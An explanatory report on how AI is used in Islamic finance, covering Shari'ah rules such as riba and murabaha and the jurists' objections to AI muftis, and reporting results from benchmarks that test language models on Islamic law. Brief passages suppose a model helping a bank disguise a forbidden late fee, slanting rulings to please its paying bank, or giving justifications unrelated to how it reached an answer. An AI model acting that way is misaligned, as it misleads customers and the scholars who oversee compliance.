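# Keeping AI systems within Shari'ah and ethical principles they do not understand

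## The rules, the scholars who interpret them, and the uses of AI

Islamic finance is banking, investment and insurance that follow the Shari'ah, the body of Islamic norms drawn from the Qur'an and the Prophet Muhammad's example. Muslims have looked to their religion for guidance on money for fourteen centuries, but according to Hayat and Malik's *Islamic Finance* (2014), the modern industry had been practiced for less than fifty years. The Islamic Financial Services Board (IFSB), an international standard-setter in Kuala Lumpur, estimated in its *Islamic Financial Stability Report 2026* (2026) that the industry held about $4.4 trillion in assets in 2025, nearly 70% of it in banks.

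These institutions have begun to use artificial intelligence to check customers' identities and answer their questions. Vendors and researchers also want it to read contracts for forbidden clauses, pick shares and carry out trades. People disagree about whether such systems understand the rules they work under, so institutions use safeguards such as limits written into code, source texts chosen by experts, review by religious scholars, and records that an auditor can follow. Judging those safeguards takes some knowledge of what the rules forbid and who decides.

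### What the rules forbid

*Riba*, usually translated as usury or interest, is the prohibited increase on a loan or in certain exchanges. If A lends B $1,000 on condition that B pays back $1,100, the extra $100 is riba. On the mainstream reading, this is true whatever the rate and whether B is a poor man or a corporation. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists under the Organization of the Islamic Conference, adopted this position in *Rulings on Usury-based Bank Transactions and Dealing with Islamic Banks* (1985). Its resolution covers both interest agreed at the outset and any increase a lender takes later for giving the debtor more time.

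Riba and interest are not exactly the same. Someone who swaps two measures of poor dates for one measure of good dates on the spot may commit riba, although nobody has lent anything. A shop that charges a higher price for buying on credit than for paying cash earns what an economist would call interest, but jurists generally do not count it as riba. Some writers go further and hold that the ban covers only excessive rates. Hayat and Malik report that many of these writers do not answer the arguments for the majority view.

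*Gharar* is excessive uncertainty about what the parties exchange, at what price or on what terms. A fisherman who sells tomorrow's catch for $500 today, whatever the net brings up, breaks the rule against it. Nearly every contract contains some uncertainty, so jurists have to decide how much is too much. Al-Dhareer, a jurist whom Hayat and Malik cite, holds that gharar voids a contract only if four conditions are met: the uncertainty is major, the contract is a financial exchange rather than a gift, the uncertainty affects a principal element such as the price or the goods, and another contract could meet the same need. The last condition allows for exceptions such as *salam*, which jurists accept and in which a buyer pays now for goods that the seller delivers later.

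*Maysir* is gambling, as when ten people each put $100 into a pot and a draw gives one of them the whole pot. Good intentions do not make it permissible. The Qur'an forbids the practice that gave the ban its name, even though, according to one early scholar, the winners gave their gains to the needy.

*Risk-sharing* is the principle that whoever takes a profit must bear a matching risk of loss. An investor breaks it by putting $10,000 into a bakery on terms that guarantee the $10,000 back and $800 a year, whether the bakery earns or loses money. Hayat and Malik derive this principle from the prohibitions. A financier who may not lend at interest has to earn money by trading an asset, leasing one or joining a business, and each of these brings the risks of ownership. The two classical contracts for joining a business are *musharaka*, a partnership in which all partners supply capital, and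 *mudaraba*, a partnership in which one partner supplies capital and the other supplies work. In capital markets, interest-bearing bonds are replaced by *sukuk*, certificates that represent ownership in underlying assets.

### A loan and a sale with the same payments

Suppose a customer wants a $20,000 car and can afford $1,000 a month for 23 months. A conventional bank would lend him $20,000 and take back $23,000, and the $3,000 difference is riba. An Islamic bank can instead use a *murabaha*, a sale at cost plus a disclosed mark-up. The customer tells the bank which car he wants and may promise to buy it. The bank buys the car from the dealer for $20,000, takes possession, and then sells it to him for $23,000 in 23 monthly instalments. He pays the same amounts on the same dates as he would with the loan.

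The contracts nonetheless give the two banks different rights, which matters when something goes wrong. The most widely used rules come from the Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI), which publishes Shari'ah and governance standards for the industry. In the table below, the middle column describes an ordinary car loan, and the right-hand column comes from AAOIFI's Shari'ah Standard No. 8, as reproduced in IslamicMarkets' *Murabahah*.

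| Event | Loan of $20,000 | Murabaha at $23,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The car burns before the bank has sold it on | The bank never owns the car, and the borrower's debt stands | The bank bears the loss |
| The customer changes his mind after the bank has bought the car | The borrower owes whatever he has drawn | The bank cannot force the sale on him; if his promise was binding, it may claim its actual loss |
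| A hidden defect appears | The borrower takes it up with the dealer | The bank answers for it, unless the contract excluded defects |
| The customer pays late | The bank charges more interest | The debt stays at $23,000; the contract may oblige the customer to give a sum to charity |

To illustrate the second row, suppose the customer breaks a binding promise and the bank can resell the car for only $18,500. The bank may claim $1,500, the difference between its cost and the resale price, but not the $3,000 profit it had hoped for, because no sale to the customer took place.

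Whether a murabaha is valid depends largely on the order of its steps. The bank may not sell the car before acquiring it, and if its purchase from the dealer is void, so is the murabaha. A customer who has already accepted the dealer's offer has bought the car himself, so no murabaha on it is possible. He also may not sell his own car to the bank and buy it back on credit, because the two sales amount to a loan. The price and the bank's profit must be fixed when the parties sign. The profit may not vary with a future interest rate, although the bank may refer to such a rate earlier, while the customer has only promised to buy.

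Jurists permit the sale and forbid the loan, most often citing a line of the Qur'an (2:275): "Allah has permitted trading and prohibited riba." The distinction rests on the view that money, unlike a car, is not a commodity. A car has a use, and its owner may ask any price for it, including a higher one for payment over time. Anyone who earns money from money alone, without any asset or enterprise, takes riba. The bank becomes a trader rather than a lender by owning the car, which exposes it to loss. In *Keeping a Promise and Murābaḥah to the Purchase Orderer* (1988), the Academy ruled that murabaha is lawful if the seller possesses the goods and carries the risk of their loss before delivery. It also refused to let the bank and customer bind each other in advance with no way out, because a mutual binding promise amounts to a sale, and a saying of the Prophet forbids people to sell what they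 do not possess. The late-payment rule follows from the same reasoning. Once the sale is complete, the $23,000 is a debt like any other, and an increase in return for more time is riba.

The bank's risk as owner is real but can be brief. Bank Negara Malaysia's *Murabahah* (2013) lists the risks of owning the asset, of its losing value and of the customer not paying. In the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Murabahah and Murabahah to the Purchase Orderer* (2015), price risk ends when the customer takes delivery, and after that the bank bears credit risk, as a lender does. The AAOIFI rules also let the bank reduce its risk before delivery. It may insure the car and add the premium to the cost, buy the car from the dealer on sale-or-return terms, and hold a security deposit from the customer. Jurists have worried about where this leads. In 1988 the Academy already noted that most Islamic banks did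 most of their business through murabaha, and it urged them to finance industrial and commercial projects as well. *Tawarruq*, in which a customer buys goods on credit and immediately sells them to a third party for cash, is even closer to lending.

A program that compares only the two payment schedules will find them identical and will not detect how the transactions differ. The differences are in who held title on which day, whether the bank took possession of the car before selling it, and who would have paid if the car had burned.

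### How a ruling reaches a product

Much of what Islamic banks follow is *fiqh*, human jurisprudence derived from the sources of the Shari'ah. Neither the Qur'an nor the Prophet's example mentions car finance, for instance. Jurists reason by analogy, by juristic preference among possible answers, and by the presumption that an established state of affairs continues. In this way they have added tobacco to the list of forbidden businesses, because smoking harms health. They also appeal to the purposes of the law (*maqasid*). The philosopher al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, named five: the protection of faith, life, intellect, posterity and wealth. Scholars have not agreed on a list, and modern scholars have proposed additions such as human dignity and freedom.

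Human reasoning leads to disagreement, which over the centuries settled into schools of law, such as the Hanafi and the Shafi'i, whose rulings may differ on the same question. Scholars also disagree about new financial instruments. Hayat and Malik give the example of futures, which are contracts to trade something at a set price on a later date. Usmani holds that futures are impermissible whatever is being traded, and whether the parties mean to speculate or to hedge. Kamali would allow commodity futures with safeguards against abuse. Most scholars probably agree with Usmani, but a customer who asked Kamali would get a different answer that is also based on scholarship.

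Such an answer is a *fatwa*, a qualified scholar's reply to a question of Islamic law. To build *SAHM*, a benchmark for testing language models on Arabic finance, Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected about 20,000 fatwas, before removing duplicates, from 13 official websites in seven Arab countries. Collective bodies try to bring some order to these rulings. The Academy passes resolutions on new questions, and AAOIFI writes detailed standards for particular contracts. Its compendium, which Elbadry and colleagues turned into test questions, contains 52 standards in 1,264 pages.

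A ruling can take years to become a standard, as the murabaha rules show. The Academy set its conditions for the contract in 1988. AAOIFI's Shari'ah board adopted rules for it in May 2000 and recast them as a standard two years later. National regulators then decide what binds their banks, and their decisions differ. The State Bank of Pakistan lists AAOIFI standards by number in a compendium for its market. It also adjusts Shari'ah standards where it sees fit. In one annex, it adds footnotes on how particular clauses "may be read", including a clause on the right of pre-emption in a sale, which it ties to local custom or law. Malaysia's central bank has written its own contract rules. It has also had a governance framework since 2011, whose expectations it strengthened in the *Shariah Governance Policy Document* (2019).

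In the last step, the institution's Shari'ah board, a panel of scholars, rules on whether its products and conduct comply, and staff then monitor and review both. When a bank calls a product compliant, it means the product meets the technical requirements of fiqh as the scholars it consulted determined them. Two banks can therefore reach different results on the same structure without either making a mistake. To be correct, an AI system's answer must also state whose ruling it reports and for which country.

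### Three kinds of system

Writers on Islamic finance use "AI" for programs that have little in common. Some are ordinary rule-based code, in which a programmer writes down the conditions and the computer applies them. One example is share screening, which checks whether a Muslim investor may hold a company's stock. The program looks up the company's line of business and rejects brewers. It then divides the company's interest-bearing debt by its market value and rejects the share if the result exceeds a cap, such as 30%. The same input always gives the same output, and a reviewer can find the line of code that produced it. But the program can use only what someone has already turned into a category or a number. People have to choose the cap, and the program cannot detect that a company has arranged its accounts to stay below it.

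A statistical classifier works from examples. To build a credit scorer, engineers collect the records of past customers, each marked as repaid or defaulted, and a training procedure adjusts numerical weights until the program's scores fit those outcomes as closely as possible. For a new applicant, the program uses these weights to combine income, payment history and other inputs into an estimated probability of default. The same method can sort contract clauses into "acceptable" and "suspect" if experts have labelled enough clauses. No one wrote a rule that a reviewer could read. The builders have only an error rate, measured on cases like those in the training data, and it may not hold for a new type of contract.

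Large language models (LLMs) are trained on huge amounts of text to produce answers word by word. A single model can explain murabaha to a customer, summarise a fatwa, draft a contract and, if its developers connect it to other software, propose a transaction or carry one out. It needs no separate training for each task, which is much of its appeal to a bank with a small Shari'ah department. Its answer can change with the wording of the question, and sometimes when the same question is repeated. A wrong answer about gharar can be as fluent as a right one, so a reader needs some knowledge of fiqh to tell them apart.

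Actual products mix these parts. An investment app may use a coded filter to exclude forbidden shares, a statistical model to forecast returns and an LLM to explain its choices. Outsiders learn very little from hearing that a bank uses AI unless they also know which part makes the decision.

### What institutions run, and what remains a proposal

The best available figures on AI use come from an IFSB survey of Islamic banks, reported in Fintech News' *Global Islamic Finance Grows 14.9%, Reaches US$3.9 Trillion in Total Assets*. The most common uses were identity verification (67%), chatbots and virtual assistance (56%), and digital footprint analysis (44%), which uses the data customers leave online. Identity verification hardly involves Islamic law, since matching a face to a passport is the same task in an Islamic bank as in any other.

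Customer service is the use with the most named examples. Two recent literature surveys, *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence* (Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues, 2026) and *Artificial Intelligence in Islamic Finance* (Zulkepli, Harun and colleagues, 2026), both cite Bank Islam Malaysia's chatbot, which helps customers navigate products and financing applications. The editorial *NLP, Sharīʿah Governance, and the Future of Islamic Finance* (Ayub, 2026) adds Dubai Islamic Bank, Abu Dhabi Islamic Bank and Kuwait Finance House. All three texts rely on earlier papers for these cases and give little technical detail, so it is unclear how many of the chatbots use an LLM rather than choosing from prepared answers. Most of the tasks described are routine, such as opening an account or checking a balance, but a customer could also ask the same chatbot a harder question, such as whether a late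 fee is lawful.

Wahed, an online investment adviser, is an often-cited example of AI in share selection. Its platform recommends portfolios that match a client's religious and ethical preferences and filters out investments that don't. The service already has clients, but it is unclear how much of the filtering is AI in any demanding sense, since ordinary code can apply a list of excluded industries and a few financial ratios.

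The evidence for other uses is weaker. Zulkepli, Harun and colleagues describe credit scoring that uses utility payments, mobile phone records and social media behaviour to reach people without a credit history, but they name no Islamic bank that lends on this basis. The 44% for digital footprint analysis suggests that some banks collect such data. Language software can also scan contracts for signs of riba or gharar, according to the same survey, which relies on a conference paper for this and again gives no example of an institution using it. Researchers linked to the Shari'ah advisory unit of Faysal Bank in Pakistan tried out ChatGPT for advisory work in 2024, according to Ayub's reference list, but this was an experiment rather than a deployment.

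Accounts of automated trading in Islamic finance are hard to reconcile. Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues write that Islamic finance applies AI mainly in automated trading and the analysis of large data sets, and they discuss systems that rebalance portfolios or execute sales with no human involved. But earlier in the same article they class the more complex uses in wealth management as pilots or work in development. They take that classification from a 2025 paper, which took it from a 2018 trade article on banking in general. It therefore predates today's language models, and it was not based on a count of Islamic banks. The safer reading is that automated portfolio management exists on a few platforms and that fully autonomous Islamic trading is, for now, mostly a subject of debate among jurists.

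Scholars have reason to debate the uses of AI early. Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues found no dedicated Shari'ah standard for AI in Islamic finance, and they report that many of the systems in use run without direct oversight by Shari'ah scholars. This gap matters little for face matching, but much more for a program that tells customers what is lawful or that buys a car on the bank's behalf and resells it. The order of the steps in that sale determines whether the profit is trade or riba.

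## What it means to lack ethical understanding

The complaint that an AI system does not understand the Shari'ah can mean that it gets cases wrong, that it cannot tell why a rule exists, or that it is not the kind of thing that can be held accountable for a ruling. A system may have one of these problems without the others, and a remedy for one may not address the rest.

### One missed instalment

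The customer who owes $23,000 for a car he bought through murabaha misses an instalment, and the bank wants to charge him $50. Under the late-payment rule, the bank could at most give the money to charity.

*Competence* is the ability to apply a rule like this correctly across new cases. Suppose engineers train a classifier on 5,000 late-payment clauses that experts have labelled. The classifier flags the $50 charge. It also flags a new clause in which the bank calls the $50 an "administration fee". If it keeps classifying new clauses correctly, it is competent, and it would be useful to a bank with a thousand contracts to check. But it contains only a set of weights that link wording to labels.

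*Grasp of reasons* requires more. Jurists distinguish the purpose of a ruling from its legal reason (*'illa*), the feature of a case on which the ruling depends. Their textbook example is the traveller, who may shorten his prayers. The purpose is to relieve hardship, but the 'illa is the journey. A passenger on a comfortable train may therefore shorten his prayers, while a porter who carries loads all day in his home town may not. In the late-payment rule, the 'illa is an increase on the debt in return for time, and one purpose is to stop creditors from profiting when a debtor falls behind.

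The contract could instead send the $50 to a charitable foundation that the bank set up and that spends its money on advertising the bank. The classifier would probably pass this clause, because its wording matches hundreds of clauses that the experts labelled lawful. A person who knows why the money has to leave the bank would notice that the bank still benefits from it. The clause also doesn't show whether a customer who misses a payment is unwilling to pay or unable to, perhaps because he has lost his job. Jurists treat the two cases differently because the Qur'an (2:280) tells creditors to give a debtor in difficulty time until things are easier.

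A better system that gets the foundation and the lost job right would still lack *accountable agency*. Suppose the bank connects such a system to its payment software, and the system takes $500 from a customer who owes nothing. The system did not mean to wrong him, it has no property from which to repay him, and no Muslim jurist would expect it to answer to God. Fiqh deals with these matters under intention (*niyya*) and legal capacity (*ahliyya*). More accurate answers would make the mistake rarer, but they would not give the system intention or legal capacity.

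### Moor's classes of ethical machine

Philosophers made similar distinctions before LLMs existed. In *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006), James Moor sorted machines into four classes, which he restated in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). The last column of the table applies his classes to an Islamic bank.

| Class | Definition | Moor's example | In an Islamic bank |
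|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time | A face-matching program that locks a customer out of his account |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built ethical considerations into it | A cash machine that checks the balance and limits withdrawals | A filter that blocks any increase in a murabaha debt |
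| Explicit ethical agent | It has, or acts as if it had, general principles that it fits to different situations | A future robot that decides whom to help first after a hurricane | An LLM that assesses unfamiliar contracts, if it does so well enough |
| Full ethical agent | It also has features such as consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human | A member of the Shari'ah board |

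The hard-coded filter clearly lacks ethical understanding. It compares today's debt with the debt at signing and stops the transaction if the figure has gone up. Moor would say that it acts according to ethics but not from ethics. It will block a $50 penalty, but it will also block a clerk from correcting a typing error that recorded the debt as only $2,300.

An LLM is harder to classify. Moor wrote in 2007 that explicit ethical robots were still futuristic, but his definition requires only that a machine act as if it had principles. He expected that a machine might acquire them through neural network training. He also allowed that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. By that standard, an LLM can be an explicit agent for some tasks and not for others. It may handle the ordinary late fee and the bank's own foundation but make mistakes on a sukuk structure that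 few people have written about.

Moor wanted to settle such questions with evidence, either by comparing a machine's decisions with people's or by asking the machine to justify its decisions. He preferred the second method because people disagree about ethics, and a good justification can show competence even where there is no agreed answer. This method is less reliable for LLMs. Developers train them to produce plausible text, so they can easily produce a persuasive justification that may not describe the process that led to the answer. It is more informative to change one fact, such as who controls the charity, and see whether the verdict changes.

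Moor also distinguished whether a machine can make a decision well from whether it should make it, which he considered a matter of human values. A robot might choose someone's next meal very well, and she could still reasonably want to choose it herself. *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* (Wandmacher, 2016) argues that Moor's weaker "ethical agents" are not agents at all. Most jurists who have written about AI would agree with Wandmacher, though their reasoning is based on fiqh.

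### The jurists' argument

According to Fazal (2026), in *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence*, the dominant view among jurists is that no machine can replace a human mufti, the scholar who issues fatwas. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A ruling requires qualified judgement by someone who is accountable for it.
2. An AI system has neither legal capacity nor intention, so it cannot be accountable.
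3. What it produces is therefore not a ruling, and is at most an aid to the person who gives one.

Someone who lacks the training to work out an answer himself may rely on a fatwa or a Shari'ah board's decision. The jurists deny that a machine's output has this authority. People often put their conclusion as "AI cannot issue a binding ruling", but a fatwa does not bind the person who asked for it, although a board's decision normally binds the bank that appointed the board.

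In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Farhan, a mufti writing on the website of Jordan's fatwa department, quotes the medieval jurist al-Nawawi's conditions for giving rulings. A mufti must be a legally accountable Muslim, trustworthy, free of sinful behaviour and defects of character, sound in mind, correct in his reasoning, and alert. No software meets these conditions as written. But as Fazal points out, the jurists who wrote such lists never considered a non-human mufti. To extend the list to machines, a jurist has to show that the reason behind each condition applies to them too.

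This is difficult for the condition of independent reasoning, because jurists themselves relaxed it. Fazal traces the change from the eleventh century, when leading scholars held that a mufti must be a *mujtahid*, someone able to derive rulings from the sources himself. Al-Amidi later accepted a jurist who could derive rulings by the method of an existing school. Ibn al-Salah allowed a mere follower of a school to answer when nobody better was available, and by the middle of the thirteenth century the practice was widespread. Ibn Daqiq al-'Id defended it, arguing that strict requirements would cause great difficulty, and asked only that the mufti be upright and know his school. A defender of machine fatwas could argue that if reporting a school's established view is enough, an LLM with the right books might qualify, especially when a customer cannot reach a scholar.

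The later jurists still required uprightness. A customer who cannot check an answer has to trust its source. A good record over thousands of test questions might justify some of that trust, but it does not cover everything that uprightness is supposed to guarantee, such as refusing to slant an answer to please the bank that pays for it. A chatbot's answers depend on choices that its developer and the bank make without the customer seeing them. Because of a similar worry, Nazeer Ayyad, the Grand Mufti of Egypt, called at a conference in August 2025 for fatwa councils, not technology companies, to supervise systems that generate fatwas.

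Other objections concern ability. Shawqi Allam, Ayyad's predecessor, gave four reasons against a robot mufti in a paper for the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's 2025 session, which Fazal summarises. He argued that a robot cannot properly understand the particular case, assign it to the right category of fiqh, tell when an answer applies to everyone, or perceive how time, place, circumstances and custom alter the answer. All four are predictions about performance, and a good enough system would prove them wrong. The point about custom is also partly about information. A mufti in Amman may not know how car dealers in Jakarta hand over a vehicle, but someone could supply that information to him or to the software.

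Farhan also argues that a lifeless machine lacks the divine help a God-fearing mufti receives in reaching his rulings. No test could settle whether this is true. For a believer, it is a good reason to ask a person. But devout scholars disagree with one another, so it does not give an outsider a way to recognise a correct answer.

Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues, in their University of Malaya analysis, start from a classical distinction between the capacity to acquire rights and the capacity to perform legal acts. A child has the first from birth and gains the second in stages. A small child's contracts are void, but a child old enough to tell benefit from harm may make limited transactions with a guardian's approval. Perhaps an AI system that trades for a client is like the older child, and the bank is like the guardian.

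Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues reject the comparison between an AI system and a child. They argue that a child is a human being who will grow into full responsibility, whereas an AI system will never become responsible, even if it calculates better than any child. They regard it as a tool and argue that the law should attribute its actions to whoever designed, owns or uses it. Those may be three different parties, so this does not settle who is liable for an error.

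Their conclusion is sensible, but the point about growing up is weak. An adult with a permanent and severe mental illness may never gain the capacity to act, yet fiqh still gives him rights and a guardian. He differs from the software because he is human. Having a mind also cannot be a condition of every kind of capacity, since a company has none. The Malaysian central bank's rules on tawarruq, which the same article quotes, allow a contracting party to be a natural person or a legal entity. A natural person must have a sound mind and be able to tell benefit from harm, while a legal entity only has to be eligible to acquire rights and assume responsibilities.

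The International Islamic Fiqh Academy held in *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developing and using AI is permissible by default, on conditions such as a lawful purpose, the prevention of harm, and transparency. It also recommended studying whether the law may grant AI legal personality. It is therefore fair to say that AI has no legal capacity under current law, but the Academy has left the question open.

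Legal personality would not make a machine a mufti, though. A company has legal personality and can buy and sell cars, but it cannot issue a fatwa; its Shari'ah board consists of people. The accountability that matters for rulings is religious, meaning that a person answers to God for his choices. Kannike and Fahm (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Ethical Perspective*, connect this accountability to intention, writing that in Islamic ethics a morally significant act must come from a conscious and deliberate choice.

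Moor would object that consciousness is unnecessary, since a chess computer plays well without it. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a machine without consciousness must give bad answers, but it misses the jurists' concern about who is accountable for the answer. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor suggested that people could hold a malfunctioning robot causally responsible and repair it. Repairing the robot may prevent further mistakes, but it does not make the robot answerable for what it did. On this narrower point the jurists' premise is strong. Nobody has shown that present systems form intentions in the religious sense, and it is unclear what evidence would show it.

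If both premises hold, an AI system is at most an aid, and its output is not a ruling until a qualified person adopts it. This does not imply that the output is inaccurate or accurate. Scholars consult printed manuals of fiqh every day, though a manual has no intention either. Farhan accordingly permits muftis to use AI to draft, search the opinions of different schools and find similar cases, provided that they still work with the primary sources themselves.

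That proviso matters because if a scholar receives 200 drafted answers in the morning and approves them all by noon, the software has in effect decided the cases, even if the bank calls it an aid. Kannike and Fahm worry about this kind of moral complacency, in which people hand their responsibilities over to an algorithm. Whether a system is an aid depends on what the scholar does with its output, so a bank cannot show that it is one by describing the software.

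### How far a capable model can get

Much of the writing against AI muftis underrates the technology. Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues class all present AI as "narrow", meaning systems for one task that have no general reasoning, such as facial recognition or high-frequency trading. The description fits those examples much better than it fits an LLM, since a single LLM handles many kinds of task.

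Moor thought in 2007 that the most serious objection to ethical robots was their lack of common-sense knowledge. LLMs have since absorbed a great deal of that knowledge from text, which weakens the objection. A capable model asked about the $50 charge can explain that increasing a debt in return for more time is riba. If told that the charity belongs to the bank, it may well point out that the bank is getting its money back. How often models manage this needs to be measured and will vary with the topic. But it would be odd to insist that a system had no grasp of reasons if it regularly stated the right reason and changed its answer when that reason no longer applied.

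People also differ in how well they understand a rule. A bank clerk may know that late fees are forbidden but not why. A trained Shari'ah officer can give the textbook reason, and a leading jurist can also explain why other schools give a different one. The Prophet forbade exchanging gold for gold in unequal amounts, and likewise silver, wheat, barley, dates and salt. Jurists had to work out what these six goods have in common. Hanafis identified the 'illa (the reason for the ruling) as their being sold by weight or volume, and Shafi'is as their being currency or food. A Hanafi therefore forbids swapping two kilos of iron for one, while a Shafi'i allows it. Understanding this rule means knowing the different reasons proposed for it, which school holds each, and what each implies for other goods such as iron.

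Purposes are harder still, because they are broader than an 'illa and jurists disagree about how far to rely on them. The Grand Mufti of Chad, Ahmad al-Nur al-Hallu, named the absence of reasoning from purposes as one of the main problems with AI in fatwas, alongside biased algorithms and the loss of human context and religious responsibility. A model can write a paragraph about the preservation of wealth, but it might not apply that purpose if a bank asked for help designing a late fee under another name.

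The critics' argument about the nature of a fatwa is better than their argument about computing power. Fazal complains that jurists have come to treat a fatwa as an answer to a narrow question, when historically it was part of a conversation about how a particular person should live. A sufficiently accurate machine could presumably supply an answer. But in a conversation, a mufti who hears that a customer missed an instalment will ask why. He may learn that the customer lost his job and advise the bank to wait. A chatbot can ask questions too, but only if its developers design it to, and the bank paying for it has an interest in collecting the debt.

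Competence comes in degrees, and grasp of reasons probably does too. But a model does not seem able to acquire accountable agency through better training.

### Safeguards for each lack

If a system's competence is poor, its builders should test it on new cases from the school and country it will serve, and give it source texts that experts have chosen and keep up to date. When a rule can be reduced to a number, a programmed constraint is safer than any amount of training. Ordinary code can guarantee that the murabaha debt never rises above $23,000, whatever the model proposes. Builders can also have the system abstain from questions it answers badly. Farhan doubts that a machine can judge when a mufti should withhold an answer, so builders need to test this ability too.

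A system with a weak grasp of reasons needs different tests, which keep the wording the same but change the decisive fact. Its training examples should give the reason along with the verdict. Above all, scholars need to review new products before launch, because that is where familiar wording is most likely to hide an unfamiliar result. The programmed constraint is of little use here, since the debt stays at exactly $23,000 when the bank's own foundation collects the $50.

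The remedy for the model's lack of accountable agency lies outside the model. A qualified scholar has to adopt the ruling as his own, with enough time and information to reject it, and an audit trail has to show who he was and what he saw. These steps don't improve the answer by themselves, and the scholar can still approve a wrong one. But in the jurists' view, the bank would need him even if the model never made a mistake.

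A chatbot that answers customers at midnight cannot wait for someone to approve each answer. Its bank could have the Shari'ah board approve a set of answers in advance, so that the chatbot delivers rulings the board has already made. That set would cover an ordinary question about late fees, but a customer who adds that he has lost his job should speak to a person.

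## How well AI models apply Shari'ah rules

Competence is the part of understanding that tests measure best. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested language models on questions about Islamic law. The strongest commercial models got most answers right. Smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often used the correct legal terms but gave wrong rulings, and models built for Arabic did little better. Nearly all the models named in the studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better than the figures below.

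### Rulings in the model's own words

Elbadry and colleagues ran 20 models through SAHM, their Arabic benchmark. Each model answered 2,000 questions taken from fatwas, once by picking one of four options and separately in writing. It also wrote answers to 811 questions on AAOIFI's standards. Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded each written answer out of 10 against a reference answer. It gave up to 4 points for the central ruling and its justification, 2 for conditions and exceptions, 2 for accuracy, 1 for clear Arabic and 1 for directness. As a check, OpenAI's GPT-4o regraded the answers from most of the models.

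| Model | Fatwa questions, four options (% right) | Fatwa questions, written (Gemini's grade) | Fatwa questions, written (GPT-4o's grade) | AAOIFI standards, written (Gemini's grade) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.9 | 9.16 | 9.32 | 9.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.8 | 8.81 | 9.18 | 8.04 |
| GPT-5 | 90.8 | 8.05 | – | 8.80 |
| GPT-4o | 87.7 | 6.52 | 8.04 | 6.66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.7 | 5.19 | 7.35 | 6.17 |
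| Fanar 9B (Arabic) | 74.5 | 4.46 | 5.15 | 4.96 |
| ALLaM 7B (Arabic) | 74.4 | 4.22 | 4.49 | 4.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1 | 1.40 | 0.71 | 2.52 |

A high grade does not guarantee a usable answer. A model might explain murabaha but leave out that the bank must acquire the car before selling it. The answer might lose only the 2 points for conditions and score 8 out of 10, although a bank that followed it could end up with a void contract.

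The grades are more useful for ranking models than for judging any one of them. Two human experts graded 200 of the answers, and their marks had a correlation of 0.92 with Gemini's. But GPT-4o graded the fatwa answers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, more than two points higher than Gemini did. Gemini 3 Flash, which came first under both judges, may also have had an advantage because an earlier Gemini model drafted the reference answers on the standards before experts corrected them. Changing the judge does not remove any such advantage.

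Elbadry and colleagues conclude that models are better at recognising a correct ruling than at producing one. They cite Opus 4.5, which scored 91.8% on the four-option questions but only 8.81 out of 10 for its written answers, and GPT-5, which scored 90.8% and 8.05.

The two scales measure different things. The percentage is the share of questions answered correctly, while the grade is an average of partial marks. A model could average about 9 by giving the right ruling every time but usually losing a point for a missing detail, or by writing 90 perfect answers and 10 worthless ones.

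Lucky guesses also raise multiple-choice scores. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Opus 4.5's score of 0.918 gives a *k* of about 0.89, close to its grade of 8.81 out of 10 for written answers. Gemini 3 Flash did better on written answers than on multiple choice even before this correction. It is therefore unproven that the best models do worse on written answers.

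The gap is probably real for the smallest models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same formula estimates the share of known answers at 52%, yet its written answers scored 1.40 from one judge and 0.71 from the other. ALLaM, a Saudi model, has a smaller gap under both judges. Gemma 3 27B reaches 74% by the formula, and its gap is large when Gemini grades the written answers but almost zero when GPT-4o does. A better comparison would count how often the written answers to the same 2,000 questions give the wrong ruling. This should not be hard, because the judge already flags answers that contradict the reference.

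The paper also treats the models' long answers as a sign of uncertainty. These answers were typically about 300 words, compared with about 50 for human fatwas. However, the models were instructed to answer in detail and give supporting evidence where possible, so the length may only reflect those instructions.

### The right framework and the wrong rule

Gemma 3 27B got 81% of the four-option fatwa questions right. It did much worse on a test that several of the same researchers built from SAHM's questions on the AAOIFI standards, with more carefully made wrong options. That test, described in *Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), is based on the fact that many financial questions have two correct answers. When a customer pays late, for instance, American consumer-credit rules let the lender earn a fee and further interest, but AAOIFI's do not.

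The researchers rewrote each question to remove every Islamic term, so that murabaha, for example, became a description of what the customer wants to buy. They then gave the model four answers to choose from:

- a correct Islamic answer, taken from SAHM;
- a correct Western answer, based on the text of conventional regulations;
- an incorrect Islamic answer;
- an incorrect Western answer.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the Western answers and both incorrect ones, and experts checked them. The incorrect answers keep the same standard numbers and scholarly tone as the correct ones but contain two or three substantive errors. One invents a 30% deposit and makes the client liable for damage before he takes possession, a risk the bank must bear in a murabaha.

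The researchers dropped 78 of 430 candidate questions because the Islamic and Western answers led to the same economic outcome, and another 48 because the Western answer was inaccurate. They asked twelve models the remaining 304 in English and Arabic, first without any information about the customer and then with a short cue before the question, such as "I am a Muslim" or a statement that the customer lives in Riyadh. They used fifty cue conditions and paired each question only with those that made sense for it.

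Their main measure is the *Islamic Fake Rate*, the share of a model's Islamic choices that are wrong:

Islamic Fake Rate = incorrect Islamic answers ÷ (correct Islamic answers + incorrect Islamic answers)

Gemma 3 27B answered 48 questions about shares, sukuk and other securities with the cue "I want a Shariah-compliant option". It chose the correct Islamic answer 17 times, the incorrect Islamic answer 29 times and the correct Western answer twice. Its Islamic Fake Rate, the share of its Islamic answers that were incorrect, was 29 ÷ (17 + 29), or 63%. A test that recorded only the choice of framework would have given it a success rate of 46 out of 48, or 96%.

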